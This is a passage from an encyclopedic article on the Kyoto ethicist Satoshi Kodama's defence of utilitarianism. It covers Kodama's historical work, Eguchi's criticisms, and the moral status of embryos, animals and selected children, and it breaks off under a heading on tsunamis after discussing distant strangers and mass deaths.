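# Satoshi Kodama on utilitarianism, AI and the moral standing of new beings

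## Who Satoshi Kodama is and what kind of utilitarianism Kodama defends

Satoshi Kodama (児玉聡) is a Japanese moral philosopher and professor of ethics at Kyoto University who defends utilitarianism and studies its history. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or rule is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's well-being equally. Kodama also works in bioethics, including organ transplants, end-of-life care and the allocation of scarce treatment, and writes mainly in Japanese.

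Kodama studied at Kyoto University from first degree to doctorate. According to *児玉 聡*, Kodama's entry in the university's staff database, Kodama joined the medical ethics department of the University of Tokyo's medical school in October 2003, became a lecturer there in 2007, returned to Kyoto as associate professor in April 2012 and has been a full professor since April 2022. Kodama's early papers are mostly on Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer who gave utilitarianism its classical form. From 2006, Kodama also published many papers on brain death, transplants and the withdrawal of treatment.

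Nakano-Okuno, Suzuki and Kodama (2018) recall in *Review of Bart Schultz, The Happiness Philosophers* that the three of them "used to constitute the Kyoto utilitarian school in Japan". They had divided the classical authors between them, with Kodama working on Bentham and William Godwin, Makoto Suzuki on John Stuart Mill, and Mariko Nakano-Okuno on Henry Sidgwick.

### The parts of the theory

Utilitarianism combines four claims. Only consequences make an act right or wrong. Among consequences, only well-being counts. One outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being in total. A unit of well-being has the same weight whoever enjoys it.

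Suppose a town can pay for one of two schemes that would benefit three residents. Scheme A would raise their well-being by 9, 1 and 1 units, and scheme B by 4, 4 and 5. The totals are 11 and 13, so a utilitarian mayor chooses B. If the first resident is the mayor's sister and the mayor counts her gains double, A's total becomes 20 and B's becomes 17, but impartiality forbids this double counting. A third scheme, C, would raise their well-being by 12, 1 and 1. Its total is 14, so it beats B even though two of the three residents get almost nothing. The total doesn't depend on how the gains are distributed, and much of the argument over utilitarianism and justice starts from this fact.

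### Utility against intuition

Kodama's first single-authored book, 『功利と直観』 (*Utility and Intuition*, 2010), is a 340-page introduction to the history of British and American ethics. It presents that history as a long contest between utilitarianism and intuitionism, the view that some moral principles are known directly and do not depend on their consequences. The book grew out of an intensive lecture course at Kyoto, according to *「功利主義vs直観主義」論争の変遷と現代倫理学における直観の方法論的意義の解明* (Kodama, 2010), a report on the research grant behind it. The next year's report, under the same title, calls intuitionism the opponent that utilitarianism has always had (Kodama, 2011). The project followed the dispute through three periods (before 1900, 1900 to 1950, and after 1950) and then into bioethics.

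This division predates Kodama. Suzuki (鈴木英仁), in *ミルと直観主義道徳哲学についてのノート*, a note on Mill and intuitionist moral philosophy, describes how Mill sorted philosophers into an "inductive" school, which derives all knowledge from experience, and an "intuitive" school, which holds that the mind can know truth directly. Mill's reasons were partly political. In the *Autobiography*, Mill complained that appeals to intuition prop up false doctrines and bad institutions because they let people hold any deep-rooted belief without justifying it.

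Kodama (2013) gives the clearest statement for the twentieth century in *功利主義批判としての「善に対する正の優先」の検討*, a paper on the American political philosopher John Rawls that draws on the book. In 1903 G. E. Moore separated the question of what is good in itself from the question of what one ought to do. He thought that people can know goodness only by intuition, and that no one can define it as pleasure or anything else. But he remained a consequentialist about right action, defining the right act as the one that produces the most good. In 1930 W. D. Ross turned Moore's argument against that definition, arguing that rightness is no more definable than goodness and that we know its rules by intuition too. Kodama reads Rawls's later complaint that utilitarians misdescribe our sense of justice as reopening the same dispute.

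Moore is hard to place in a history that sets intuitionists against utilitarians, because he was an intuitionist about the good but close to the utilitarians about the right. Immanuel Kant is even harder to place, since textbooks usually present his ethics of duty as the opposite of utilitarianism. Kodama saw this difficulty, and in the 2011 report hoped to get beyond the picture of Kant as the utilitarians' adversary. Kodama (2015), in *功利主義と直観主義の論争に対するカント倫理学の影響とその現代的意義の考察*, reports on a follow-up project about how utilitarians from Bentham onwards understood Kant.

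In practice, an intuitionist can offer a strong, widely shared moral conviction as evidence in its own right, while a utilitarian thinks the same conviction still needs a reason. In *書評 児玉聡著『実践・倫理学』*, a review of Kodama's 2020 textbook on practical ethics, Nagato (2021) says that what Kodama values most in the book is this habit of asking whether a "good reason" supports a moral position.

The Japanese Society for Ethics gave Kodama its Watsuji Prize in October 2011, probably for 『功利と直観』, which had come out eleven months earlier. This is inferred from the dates, since no work is listed in Kyoto University's entry for the prize.

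### The 2012 introduction

『功利主義入門』 (*Introduction to Utilitarianism*) is a short paperback for people new to ethics. Within weeks of its publication, the ethicist Satoshi Eguchi (江口聡) of Kyoto Women's University presented a commentary on it to a study group on economic thought. The commentary, *児玉聡『功利主義入門』へのコメント* (Eguchi 2012), is a good guide to what Kodama defends because it quotes the book at length and goes through it objection by objection.

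In part of the book, a character called J-mi (J美) reads Bentham. J-mi notices that people seek pleasure and avoid pain, and finds it natural to take both into account when deciding what to do. Since people live in society, they must also think of others, so living ethically means making people happy as far as one can.

One chapter of Kodama's defence of utilitarianism concerns Godwin, who argued in 1793 that a person who can save only one life from a fire should rescue a great writer before a chambermaid, even if the chambermaid is the rescuer's own mother. Many readers will reject utilitarianism if it requires that. Kodama answers with indirect and rule utilitarianism, in which people follow rules and keep up attachments that do the most good in general, rather than calculating the total good before each act. For example, a world in which parents and children look after each other is plausibly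 happier.

Kodama sets out the three standard accounts of well-being: pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences, and objective interests such as health. Each has problems. Defenders of preference accounts must explain how to treat desires about events after one's death, the earlier wishes of a person who now has Alzheimer's disease, and the preferences of people who have learned to want little because they have little. Kodama remarks that objective interests only provide the foundations on which a person can become happy.

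Much of Kodama's case for utilitarianism draws on public health. Kodama uses the field's history to show utilitarian thinking in practice, and uses the field to address the charge that utilitarians are paternalists, people who would restrict someone's freedom for that person's own good. Public health suits both purposes because health ministries are used to comparing totals across populations, where a small reduction in risk for each of a million people adds up to many lives, and because they have coercive powers. In the 2011 report, Kodama takes tobacco control as the test case and suggests that utilitarianism can play an important role as the normative basis of public health.

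### Rights, liberty and paternalism

Kodama gives a fuller account of rights in the paper on Rawls. Rawls's slogan, "the priority of the right over the good", combines several accusations against utilitarians: that they cannot explain ordinary convictions about justice, have no principle of distribution, count unjust desires the same as any others, and are not liberals. Kodama concludes that each accusation is either unfair or not decisive.

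Kodama relies mainly on secondary rules. For a utilitarian, the principle of utility is the only first principle, and rights, liberty and justice are secondary rules that draw their authority from the good they do. Mill's harm principle, under which society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, is one such rule, and Mill expressly declined to base it on abstract right. Rawls wrote that utilitarians regard convictions about justice as a socially useful illusion, which Kodama thinks was a slip. Mill called justice the most sacred and binding part of morality. But nations and individuals disagree about what justice requires, and without an outside standard they will settle the matter by personal taste.

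Kodama concedes that the principle of utility contains no rule for distribution, and that Bentham's maxim that everybody is to count for one only tells us to treat like cases alike. But Kodama denies that this is a defect in itself. Mill accepted that it may be a duty to steal medicine to save a life, or to kidnap the only qualified doctor and force them to treat the patient. Kodama leaves open whether a theory that allows this is faulty or whether it is fanatical to insist on justice whatever happens, and puts the burden of proof on the critic.

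That example is easy for a utilitarian, since most people would take the medicine. Rawls's own case is harder, because in it a majority gains more from suppressing a minority's freedom than the minority loses. Kodama answers that firm rules protecting liberty do more good in the long run than exceptions would. The American philosopher Michael Sandel, whose reading of Rawls Kodama discusses, objects that this makes liberty depend on an empirical forecast. Kodama does not dispute that a utilitarian might sometimes put the good of society before an individual's freedom. This is a real weakness of the view, and Kodama replies only that it does not make utilitarians illiberal in principle.

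Kodama counts even unjust desires, following Bentham, who counted every pleasure, including the vilest pleasure a criminal takes in a crime. The crime is still wrong because it causes much more pain than pleasure. Bentham left nothing out because people who excluded "immoral" pleasures had excluded those of homosexuals. Kodama admits that if everything counts, the preferences of a hostile majority might justify racial discrimination or a ban on homosexuality. In response, Kodama draws on the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who divided moral thinking into two levels. In daily life people follow simple intuitive rules, including rules against violating rights. When they have to choose or revise the rules, they turn to critical thinking, which considers all preferences but discards those that rest on false beliefs or that their holder could not accept as universal. If the result still offends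 our sense of justice, Kodama adds, our sense of justice may be mistaken. Intuitionists will find that last step the least acceptable. Kodama says that a full answer would need another paper.

Kodama sides with the Japanese legal philosopher Tatsuo Inoue on the charge that utilitarianism is illiberal. Inoue pointed out that utilitarians give a life of pachinko the same value as a life of poetry if the two are equally satisfying and no one else is affected. Because utilitarianism is neutral between ways of living in this sense, it hardly imposes a particular one on people.

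This structure leaves the most to decide about paternalism. The harm principle covers smoke that reaches other people but not damage to the smoker's own lungs. Because the principle is only a secondary rule, a utilitarian still has to ask whether a given restriction would do enough good to outweigh the loss of freedom. In 2016 Kodama, Hiroaki Itai and Akira Inoue published "Rethinking Nudge: Libertarian Paternalism and Classical Utilitarianism". A nudge changes how choices are presented to steer people without forbidding anything, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Its American advocates Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call such policies "libertarian paternalism". If a nudge and a ban work equally well, a utilitarian has reason to prefer the nudge because it takes away less freedom. That follows from utilitarianism, but the paper's title doesn't establish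 that its authors agree.

### Eguchi's objections

Eguchi, a friendly critic, contributed to the same 2006 volume on utilitarianism and bioethics as Kodama. In the commentary, Eguchi calls 『功利主義入門』 an excellent introduction that one can recommend widely. Eguchi praises its plain style, its history of public health and above all its treatment of liberty, and expects it to dispose of the stale objections to utilitarianism.

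Kodama's account still has considerable gaps. Eguchi finds that the words "rights" and "justice" hardly occur, although one chapter does discuss equality. Retributive justice, the idea that wrongdoers deserve punishment, seems to be missing, along with questions of blame and responsibility. Kodama also doesn't ask whether to maximise total or average well-being. The two goals agree when the population stays the same, as in the town with three residents, but adding a fourth resident whose life is barely good raises the total and lowers the average. Eguchi therefore thinks the omission matters for bioethics and population policy.

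Eguchi's most serious complaint is that Kodama gives utilitarianism no foundation. Moving from the fact that people seek pleasure to the claim that they ought to promote it looks like a textbook fallacy. J-mi does ask why someone with no interest in ethics should pursue the general happiness, but settles for the answer that well-made laws can bring such people into line. Eguchi points out that this answers a legislator's question but gives no reason to the person who asked "why should I?" Even a short argument in the style of the Australian utilitarian Peter Singer would have helped: each of us wants our own happiness, morality has to be universal, and so we should promote everyone's.

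Eguchi argues that Kodama shows the same habit when discussing moral psychology. Kodama accepts that emotion drives much of moral judgement, then asks how to motivate people to help others. Eguchi finds it strange that Kodama doesn't ask whether the theory needs revising. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposes about five separate foundations of morality, including care, fairness and loyalty. Eguchi suggests that utilitarianism may attract us because it takes our intuition about care and extends it, by way of fairness, to everyone. If so, the objection affects more than one chapter, because the contest between utilitarianism and intuition in 『功利と直観』 would become a contest between some intuitions and others.

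I found no reply to Eguchi in the university's database or in *研究業績*, the publication list of Kyoto's Center for Applied Philosophy and Ethics (CAPE), but some later work covers the same ground. The Rawls paper, published seven months afterwards, deals with rights and justice at length, and the 2020 textbook begins with the death penalty. Kodama (2018), in *功利主義と進化論の理論的・思想史的関係についての研究*, reports on a project about why Mill and Sidgwick did not accept evolutionary theory and how accurately Singer has used it. The foundation of Kodama's utilitarianism is still its weak point. Kodama argues in the Rawls paper that disagreement about justice calls for an outside standard. That is a good reason to want one, but it does not show that the standard has to be utility. A defender of natural rights could accept the argument and propose a different standard.

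## Embryos, animals and designed children as tests of who counts

Utilitarians have to decide whose well-being counts before they can add it up. The mayor choosing between two schemes counted three residents but left out the cows on the nearest farm, the embryos in the hospital freezer and any child the residents might have next year. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. These three cases show where utilitarians and their opponents disagree about which beings have it.

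### Singer's test and its rivals

Bentham wrote in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer developed this remark into an argument in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He starts with equality among humans, which he says cannot consist in having the same abilities, because people differ in intelligence, strength and kindness. It has to be a rule about how to treat people, which is to give similar interests equal weight, whoever has them. Singer calls this equal consideration of interests.

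A being has interests only if it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. A stone has no interest in not being kicked down the road, but a mouse does. Since the rule applies regardless of species, the mouse's pain counts as much as a similar pain in a human. Discounting it only because the mouse is of another species is speciesism. Singer took this word from the British psychologist Richard Ryder and used it as a parallel to racism.

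Equal consideration does not require equal treatment. A slap that hurts a baby hardly bothers a horse. Unlike mice, people can also dread an operation planned for next week. Singer treats killing separately from pain. He argues that a being that sees itself as existing over time and has plans loses more by dying than one that lives from moment to moment. A being counts if it is sentient, and its other capacities affect how much a given act harms it.

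The simplest rival view gives full status to all humans because they are human. It fits what most people believe, and it protects infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities regardless of what they can do. Singer asks which property gives humans this status, since no ability belongs to every human and to no animal. Some animals can feel pain, as every human can, and some humans lack moral reasoning, as all animals do. A defender can appeal instead to loyalty to one's own kind, but Singer points out that racists make the same appeal.

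Disability also draws the strongest objections from Singer's critics. Yasunobu Nozaki (2024), in an essay on the sociologist Shinya Tateiwa, describes Tateiwa's charge that Singer and the bioethicist Helga Kuhse are human-centred after all, because humans thought up their criterion and because most humans have reason and consciousness. Tateiwa adds that some people who refuse to eat animals use the same reasoning to approve of euthanasia for disabled people. His first argument would rule out every criterion, including his own, since humans thought them all up. His second is an objection to using reason to decide who may be killed, but a much weaker objection to using sentience to decide who counts, since mice are sentient too. Neither reply removes the worry about disabled people, because Singer's view of killing does give some humans weaker protection than others.

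For embryos, the main rival to sentience as a test of moral standing is potential. A newly fertilised egg feels nothing, but in the right place it may grow into someone who does. Singer answered that a potential king does not yet have the powers of a king. That defeats the claim that potential persons have all the rights of persons, though their potential might still give them some lesser standing. The matter is more complicated now that scientists can use stem cells to build structures that resemble early embryos. Sawai, Ishida and colleagues date the first mouse "blastoid" to 2017 and the first human ones to 2021. In *The moral status of human embryo-like structures*, Sawai, Minakawa and colleagues ask whether the potential of these structures to become a fetus matters morally. On Singer's test it doesn't matter yet, because a structure without experiences has no interests, whatever it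 may become.

Kant understood dignity as a worth that one may not trade against other goods. This explains well why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. But Kant tied dignity to rational agency, so anyone who ascribes it to an early embryo needs a further reason. Japanese policy on embryos relies heavily on the word "dignity", and Kodama's work on embryos is largely about that policy.

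### The "sprout of human life"

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997. That September the Japanese government set up a 17-member Bioethics Committee that included life scientists, doctors, lawyers, writers and scholars of religion. Kodama and the medical ethicist Akira Akabayashi studied its minutes for their chapter "Neither a 'Person' nor a 'Thing'" (2010), part of a book on the stem cell debate. They focused on the subcommittee that considered whether to let scientists destroy human embryos to obtain embryonic stem cells.

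In March 2000 the subcommittee published a draft that called the human embryo the "sprout of human life". A sprout ranked below a fetus or a born human but still required careful handling. Researchers could use embryos on five conditions:

- the embryos were frozen ones left over from fertility treatment
- the couple had consented
- nobody received payment
- the work was limited to basic research at first
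- an ethics committee had reviewed it

Norio Fujisawa, a scholar of Greek philosophy on the committee, doubted that ordinary people would see a difference between life and the "sprout" of life. The legal scholar Ryuichi Ida answered that an embryo is not yet a fetus, but is not just a thing either, because it will naturally become a person. Fujisawa asked whether this was the ancient distinction between potential and actual life, and Ida agreed. The intermediate status is therefore a version of the appeal to potential, in which an embryo is owed respect because of its future but has no right to life.

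Ida also remarked that anyone who wants to allow some embryo research needs, to some degree, a rationale on which embryos are not human life. This gets the order wrong, because the embryo's status was supposed to settle which research was acceptable. The five conditions also do little to protect embryos. Consent and the ban on payment protect the couple. The rule about leftover embryos prevents scientists from creating embryos for research, but it lets them use embryos that clinics were going to discard. A utilitarian could accept most of the conditions without believing that a sprout has any moral status.

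Kodama and Akabayashi analyse the compromise without arguing that embryos really have this status. They call the phrase an eclectic solution that let the committee approve research while demanding respect for embryos, and that blurred the Western division between persons and things. The panel went ahead without a consensus. Opponents complained that the discussion had been inadequate but, as Kodama and Akabayashi point out, never explained what an adequate one would be. Supporters of research did not get everything they wanted either, because the strict official guidelines that followed in 2001 held the research back.

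Abortion makes the compromise harder to defend. Japan has permitted abortion on broad grounds since 1948, and doctors reported about 182,000 in 2014, compared with roughly a million births. If respect is supposed to grow as a human develops, it is odd to protect a frozen embryo more strictly than a fetus. A defender can reply that the pregnant woman's interests justify abortion and that no such interest is at stake in a laboratory. That is a good reply, but it relies on weighing interests, which is the utilitarian's own method.

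Kodama discussed the "sprout" phrase again in November 2018, at an international summit on human gene editing. The government had included the phrase in its 2004 *Basic Principles* on embryos, which treat research as an exception that needs scientific validity, safety and social validity. In *Genome Editing in Japan*, Kodama explained how officials had applied these principles to gene editing. In 2016 an expert panel accepted basic research on how embryos develop, but ruled out making new embryos for it. Draft guidelines in 2018 allowed scientists to edit spare embryos to improve fertility treatment, but did not allow basic research aimed at treating genetic disease, or any clinical use.

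Kodama thought this approach was consistent but piecemeal and needed a major overhaul. The principles did not cover sperm and eggs, and it was unclear whether editing those would undermine human dignity. The 2016 panel opposed clinical use, but its reasons did not come from the principles. The day after Kodama's talk, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui told the same summit about twin girls born from embryos he had edited. Kodama also wanted legislation to replace administrative guidelines, expecting it to bring more public debate. Kodama noted that the official documents mention neither Buddhism nor Confucianism.

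These criticisms concern scope and procedure, and someone who believes in the dignity of embryos could make all of them. Kodama did not propose sentience as the test in the talk. The closest thing to a utilitarian framing is the title of Kodama's 2020 essay on embryo editing, "For whose happiness?", which appears in CAPE's publication list. A utilitarian might well ask that question, but the title alone doesn't show how Kodama answers it.

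### Eating animals

Kodama is more direct about animals. Chapter 6 of the 2020 textbook 『実践・倫理学』 (*Practical Ethics*) is about vegetarianism, which had attracted much less debate in Japan than smoking. It opens with animal protection and the reasoning people use to justify eating meat, then spends about fourteen of its twenty-four pages on objections and replies. In the foreword, previewed on the publisher's website (Keiso Biblio, 2020), Kodama says the chapter gives a simple argument for why we should not eat animals. Kodama assumes that most readers eat meat and hopes that those persuaded by the argument will eat less of it. Kodama adds that ethics is a practical subject, so people who reach a conclusion they think correct have to change what they do.

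Kodama asks people to eat less meat rather than give it up entirely. This suits a utilitarian, for whom halving the harm is half as good as ending it. Someone who believes that animals have a right not to be killed could not accept killing half as many. The request also fits a pattern Nagato found throughout the book: Kodama works through the possible positions and reaches a provisional but realistic conclusion.

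The standard utilitarian argument, which comes from Singer, starts from the premise that pain is bad whoever feels it. Modern farming causes animals a great deal of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* estimates that hundreds of millions of cattle and pigs and tens of billions of chickens are killed each year. Most people in rich countries could eat well without meat, so they would mainly be giving up a taste and a habit. The argument concludes that people should stop paying for such farming, because those interests are smaller than the animals' interest in not living in pain.

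Some objections to vegetarianism are easy to answer. The fact that animals eat one another doesn't justify people eating them, because a lion has no alternative and cannot think about the matter. Even if plants feel something, people who eat meat use up more plants than vegetarians do, because livestock eat crops.

A harder objection is that one shopper makes no difference. Suppose a shop cuts its order by 100 chickens whenever its sales fall by 100. A customer who gives up one chicken has about a 1 in 100 chance of triggering a cut that spares 100 birds, so the expected saving is 1/100 × 100 = 1 bird. Critics reply that real supply chains waste so much food that the chance of triggering a cut may be far below 1 in 100. They may be right about some products, in which case the argument supports changing farm policy more strongly than changing one's own diet.

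Another objection, which troubles utilitarians in particular, is that farm animals would not exist if nobody ate them. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen joked that no one has more interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. If a pig has a life worth living and dies painlessly, and the farmer replaces it with another, total well-being need not fall. The usual reply is that life on most industrial farms is so bad that no one does an animal a favour by bringing it into existence. This reply does not apply to a well-kept pig, and whether it is good to add such a life depends on whether we should maximise total or average well-being, the question Eguchi found missing from Kodama's 2012 introduction.

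Cultured meat, grown from animal cells, seems to offer a way to eat meat with little or no slaughter. Kodama belongs to the ethics group of a research project on the subject and spoke on "The ethics of cultured meat" in Tokyo on 18 October 2022, to about 100 synthetic biologists and members of the public. According to Aiko Hibino's report on the project for fiscal 2022, the talk dealt with the aversion people express when they call cultured meat "unnatural" or "unnecessary". Hibino does not record what Kodama concluded.

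The project surveyed 4,000 people across Japan and explained cultured meat in terms of its ingredients, quality control or production method. None of the three explanations increased acceptance much. A separate analysis of earlier survey data found that seeing cultured meat as unnatural was the factor most strongly associated with rejecting it.

An intuitionist might take such widespread disgust as evidence that something is wrong. A utilitarian will ask what the word "unnatural" adds. By Mill's argument, cultured meat is natural if "natural" covers everything that happens. If the word covers only what happens without human interference, medicine and farming are unnatural too, so being unnatural cannot be what makes something wrong. The disgust is still unpleasant, which counts against cultured meat, but only slightly compared with an animal's life in a cage. A better objection is that cultured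 meat is unnecessary, since people could eat beans. But it should be compared with what people will actually eat, which for most of them is meat from animals.

The ethics group raised a more practical doubt, that people who eat cultured meat may not cut back on ordinary meat. The project also compared greenhouse gas emissions across eleven published studies. Cultured meat appeared to do better than beef but not clearly better than pork or chicken, and Hibino's team concluded that switching from beef to those meats might be enough for the climate. But that switch would be disastrous for animals. One steer yields as much meat as a hundred or more chickens, so replacing beef with chicken means that many more animals live and die on farms, usually in worse conditions. Anyone who gives animals moral status has to count this harm, which emissions comparisons don't measure.

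### Choosing which child will exist

Animals and embryos already exist when we ask whether they count morally, but parents who choose between embryos also decide which child will exist. In preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), tests their genes and transfers one to the womb. Tomohide Ibuki and Kodama discussed the practice in a 2013 article whose title translates as "Do parents have a duty to have the best child?" It appeared in the journal 『生命倫理』 (*Bioethics*), and its subtitle describes it as a critical examination of a dispute over PGD. The two had written about the concept of enhancement in 2007.

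The best-known defence of such a duty is the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, from 2001. It holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life, or at least as good a life as the others. Suppose a couple has two healthy-looking embryos, and tests suggest that the first child would have 70 units of lifetime well-being and the second 80. Savulescu thinks the couple has a moral reason to choose the second, though he does not think the state should make them do so.

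If the couple chooses the first embryo, they do not seem to wrong anyone. The first child has a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed, and the second child never exists. Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, called this the non-identity problem. People who believe that a wrong act must wrong somebody will conclude that the couple did nothing wrong. Utilitarians compare outcomes, so they can say that 80 is better than 70 even though no one is worse off. Many other people agree when the gap is large, for example when a woman could avoid having a child with a painful illness by waiting two months to conceive.

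Utilitarianism still doesn't give quite the same answer as Savulescu. His principle concerns only the child's life, while a utilitarian also counts the effects on the parents, any siblings and everyone else. A couple that could conceive without help would have to go through IVF in order to select, and the woman would bear most of the pain and risk. If the harm came to more than 10 units, a utilitarian would advise against selecting. Some advantages, such as being taller than others, also disappear if all parents select for them.

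Disabled people's organisations and many philosophers object that selection sends a hurtful message, and that much of what makes a disabled life hard is other people's behaviour. Utilitarians can accept both points as facts about well-being, but they cannot accept that selection is wrong whatever its effects. They would ask whether changing schools and workplaces would do more good than changing which children are born. The objection that "best" has no clear meaning is more fundamental, because the three accounts of well-being that Kodama set out in 2012 may rank the same two lives differently. Ibuki and Kodama's title shows that they considered whether there is such a duty, but not which of these arguments they accepted.

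Embryo selection also raises the question of moral status, since clinics usually discard the embryos that parents reject. On Singer's test, discarding them harms no one. If an embryo's potential counts morally, each rejected embryo is a loss, and a parent who tests ten embryos to find the best one has more to justify than a parent who transfers the first. Editing avoids some of this problem, because a doctor who repairs an embryo can claim to benefit the child who grows from it. The report of a November 2015 workshop on genome editing records another proposed distinction, between only cutting DNA and cutting it to insert a gene. For a utilitarian, that difference matters only through its effects, such as a greater risk of error.

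Parents who want the best life for a child must decide how much suffering belongs in it. Kodama gave three talks on this subject, which Kyoto University's database lists by title: "Should One Suffer At All?" in June 2013, a talk in Japanese at Hokkaido University that July on whether a life without suffering would be happy, and "Should We Suffer At All?" at the International Society for Utilitarian Studies in August 2014. The titles do not reveal his answers.

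For someone who equates well-being with pleasure, suffering is always bad in itself, though it can be useful. Pain warns us of injury, and people born unable to feel it often damage their bodies badly. People may also learn sympathy from hardship, or enjoy later pleasures more because of it. These benefits justify suffering only when nothing gentler could provide them. To defend suffering more strongly, one has to claim that some of it is part of what makes a life good, as when a climber would refuse a helicopter ride to the summit. Someone who equates well-being with getting what one wants can agree about the climber, but the climber chose this hardship, unlike someone born with a genetic disease.

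Kodama's 2023 paper on moral progress, published in the journal 『哲學』, began as a talk at a symposium of the Philosophical Association of Japan in May 2022. Its subtitle, "The decline and revival of progress talk", suggests that it studies how people have spoken about progress, which is different from claiming that progress has happened. Singer does make that claim in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where he describes moral concern as spreading from family and tribe to all humans and argues that it should extend to all sentient beings. Opponents of abortion tell a similar story in which embryos come next. The growth of the circle cannot show which of them is right, because each side needs a view of moral status before it can call a wider circle an improvement.

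## Distant strangers, disasters and future people

Few people dispute that a starving child abroad has moral status, but they disagree about how much we must do for people who are far away, who are among millions in need, or who have not been born yet. A utilitarian gives full weight to the well-being of all these people, even though most people feel less concern for them.

### The drowning child

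Peter Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" while nine million refugees from East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, were living in camps in India. The essay appeared in 1972. Singer asks the reader to imagine passing a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin your clothes, but hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to walk on. Singer (2022), in *The Life You Can Save*, a book first published in 2009, turns the case into an argument with three premises:

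1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything nearly as important, it is wrong not to do so.
3. By giving to aid agencies, you can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything nearly as important.

It follows that people who could give and don't are acting wrongly.

The pond example supports the second premise, which makes no exception for distance or for other people who could help. This premise is weaker than utilitarianism because it doesn't require anyone to maximise well-being, and people may keep whatever is nearly as important as the harm they could prevent. Someone who believes in rights could therefore accept it. But the premise applies again after each gift. A donor who has paid for one child's treatment can usually pay for another's, and has to continue until giving more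 would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as a life. The donor would have to give up restaurant meals early on, and private schooling soon after.

Singer recalls in a later preface that university teachers used to present the essay as a puzzle, asking students to find the flaw in an argument that seemed sound but whose conclusion seemed absurd. The economist Paul Collier objects that a person who gives a great deal while others give nothing is being made a fool of. That is a fair complaint against the others, but if two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks away, most of us would think it wrong to save just one because the second was the bystander's share.

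The philosopher John Arthur objected that by the same reasoning we ought to give strangers our spare kidneys. He trusted his intuition that we have no such duty, and rejected the argument. Chris Croy, a student at a community college in Missouri, read both authors, decided that Arthur had made a good case for donating a kidney, and gave one to a stranger. One can admire Croy without thinking that everyone who keeps both kidneys is doing wrong, so his example does not settle the matter.

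The third premise depends on facts about aid. Singer accepts that the pond example understates the cost of saving a life, since it suggests that the price of new clothes would be enough. Estimates for the most effective charities are usually a few thousand dollars per life. In their foreword to the same volume, Bill and Melinda Gates write that about 20% of children died before the age of five in 1960, 10% in 1990 and close to 5% when they were writing. They take this as evidence that aid works. But economic growth also lowered child deaths, so the figures alone don't show how much aid contributed.

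Kodama and the political philosopher Ryoko Ishikawa translated *The Life You Can Save* into Japanese in 2014. In 2018 Kodama supervised the translation of a volume containing the 1972 essay and two later ones, which the publisher's description presents as the root of effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with one's money and time.

In 2007 Kodama also translated, with a commentary, an essay on global justice by the German philosopher Thomas Pogge. Pogge thinks that the rich help to cause poverty, because their governments uphold trade rules that hurt poor countries and buy oil and minerals from dictators who have no right to sell them. If so, the rich are more like someone who helped push the child into the pond than like a passer-by, and their main duty is to stop doing harm. A utilitarian can accept Pogge's account of the causes, but will still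 compare a donation with a campaign for fairer rules by asking which is likely to do more good.

Effective altruists also ask whom to help first when many people need help, a question that Singer's pond example doesn't address. Toby Ord read Singer's essay as a philosophy student and later founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give 10% of their pre-tax income until they retire. By early 2015 they had given over £8 million. In Japan, Takeshita and Shimizu argue that effective altruism doesn't depend on utilitarianism, because one can also justify it from other forms of consequentialism and from Kant's ethics.

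Kodama's own position is harder to establish. Nagato notes that the 2020 textbook covers the duty to do good and the moral value of motives, but Kyoto University's database lists nothing by Kodama specifically about effective altruism.

Utilitarians have a reason to ask for less than Singer's premises imply, because a smaller request can raise more money. If a campaign asks 1,000 people for half their income and 10 agree, it raises the equivalent of 5 incomes. If it asks for 5% and 300 agree, it raises 15. Singer himself suggests a modest percentage for most donors. This reasoning is the indirect utilitarianism that Kodama used to answer Godwin's fire case.

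### A million deaths

In 2009 the Japanese Society for Ethics' annual journal published a paper by Kodama whose title translates as "How many times worse are a million deaths than one?" According to its subtitle, the paper is about the implications of recent research in moral psychology for utilitarianism. Kodama's conclusion, and whose experiments Kodama used, are not clear from the title and subtitle. The American psychologist Paul Slovic did the best-known research on the question in those years.

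In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), Slovic writes that people will go to great lengths to rescue one person in trouble but often become indifferent when that person is "one of many". In an experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, participants who had just earned five dollars could give some of it to a children's charity. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38, those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave only $1.43.

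In another study, people said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. Respondents reacted to the proportion saved as well as the number.

In *Valuing life*, written in 2024, Slovic explains such results by diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further death adds less to our reaction than the one before. If our reaction grew with the square root of the number of deaths, a million deaths would seem only 1,000 times as bad as one, and the millionth death would add about one two-thousandth of what the first did. Slovic thinks the reaction may even shrink as the number of deaths grows.

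A utilitarian would answer the question in Kodama's title with roughly "a million times", if the people who die would otherwise have had similar lives. The answer may be higher, because a disaster on that scale also destroys the hospitals, farms and families that survivors depend on. The experiments seem to support utilitarians, because they show that strong moral feelings can be badly wrong about numbers.

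The experiments are less damaging to intuitionists than this suggests. Hardly anyone who stops to think believes that the millionth victim matters less than the first, and an intuitionist can call this considered judgement an intuition too. The experiments discredit only the unreflective reaction. They also leave utilitarians with a practical problem, because people who accept that each victim matters equally may still give nothing. Charities respond by showing donors one child's face. A utilitarian can approve of that, provided the money then goes where it does the most good.

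### Fleeing a tsunami alone

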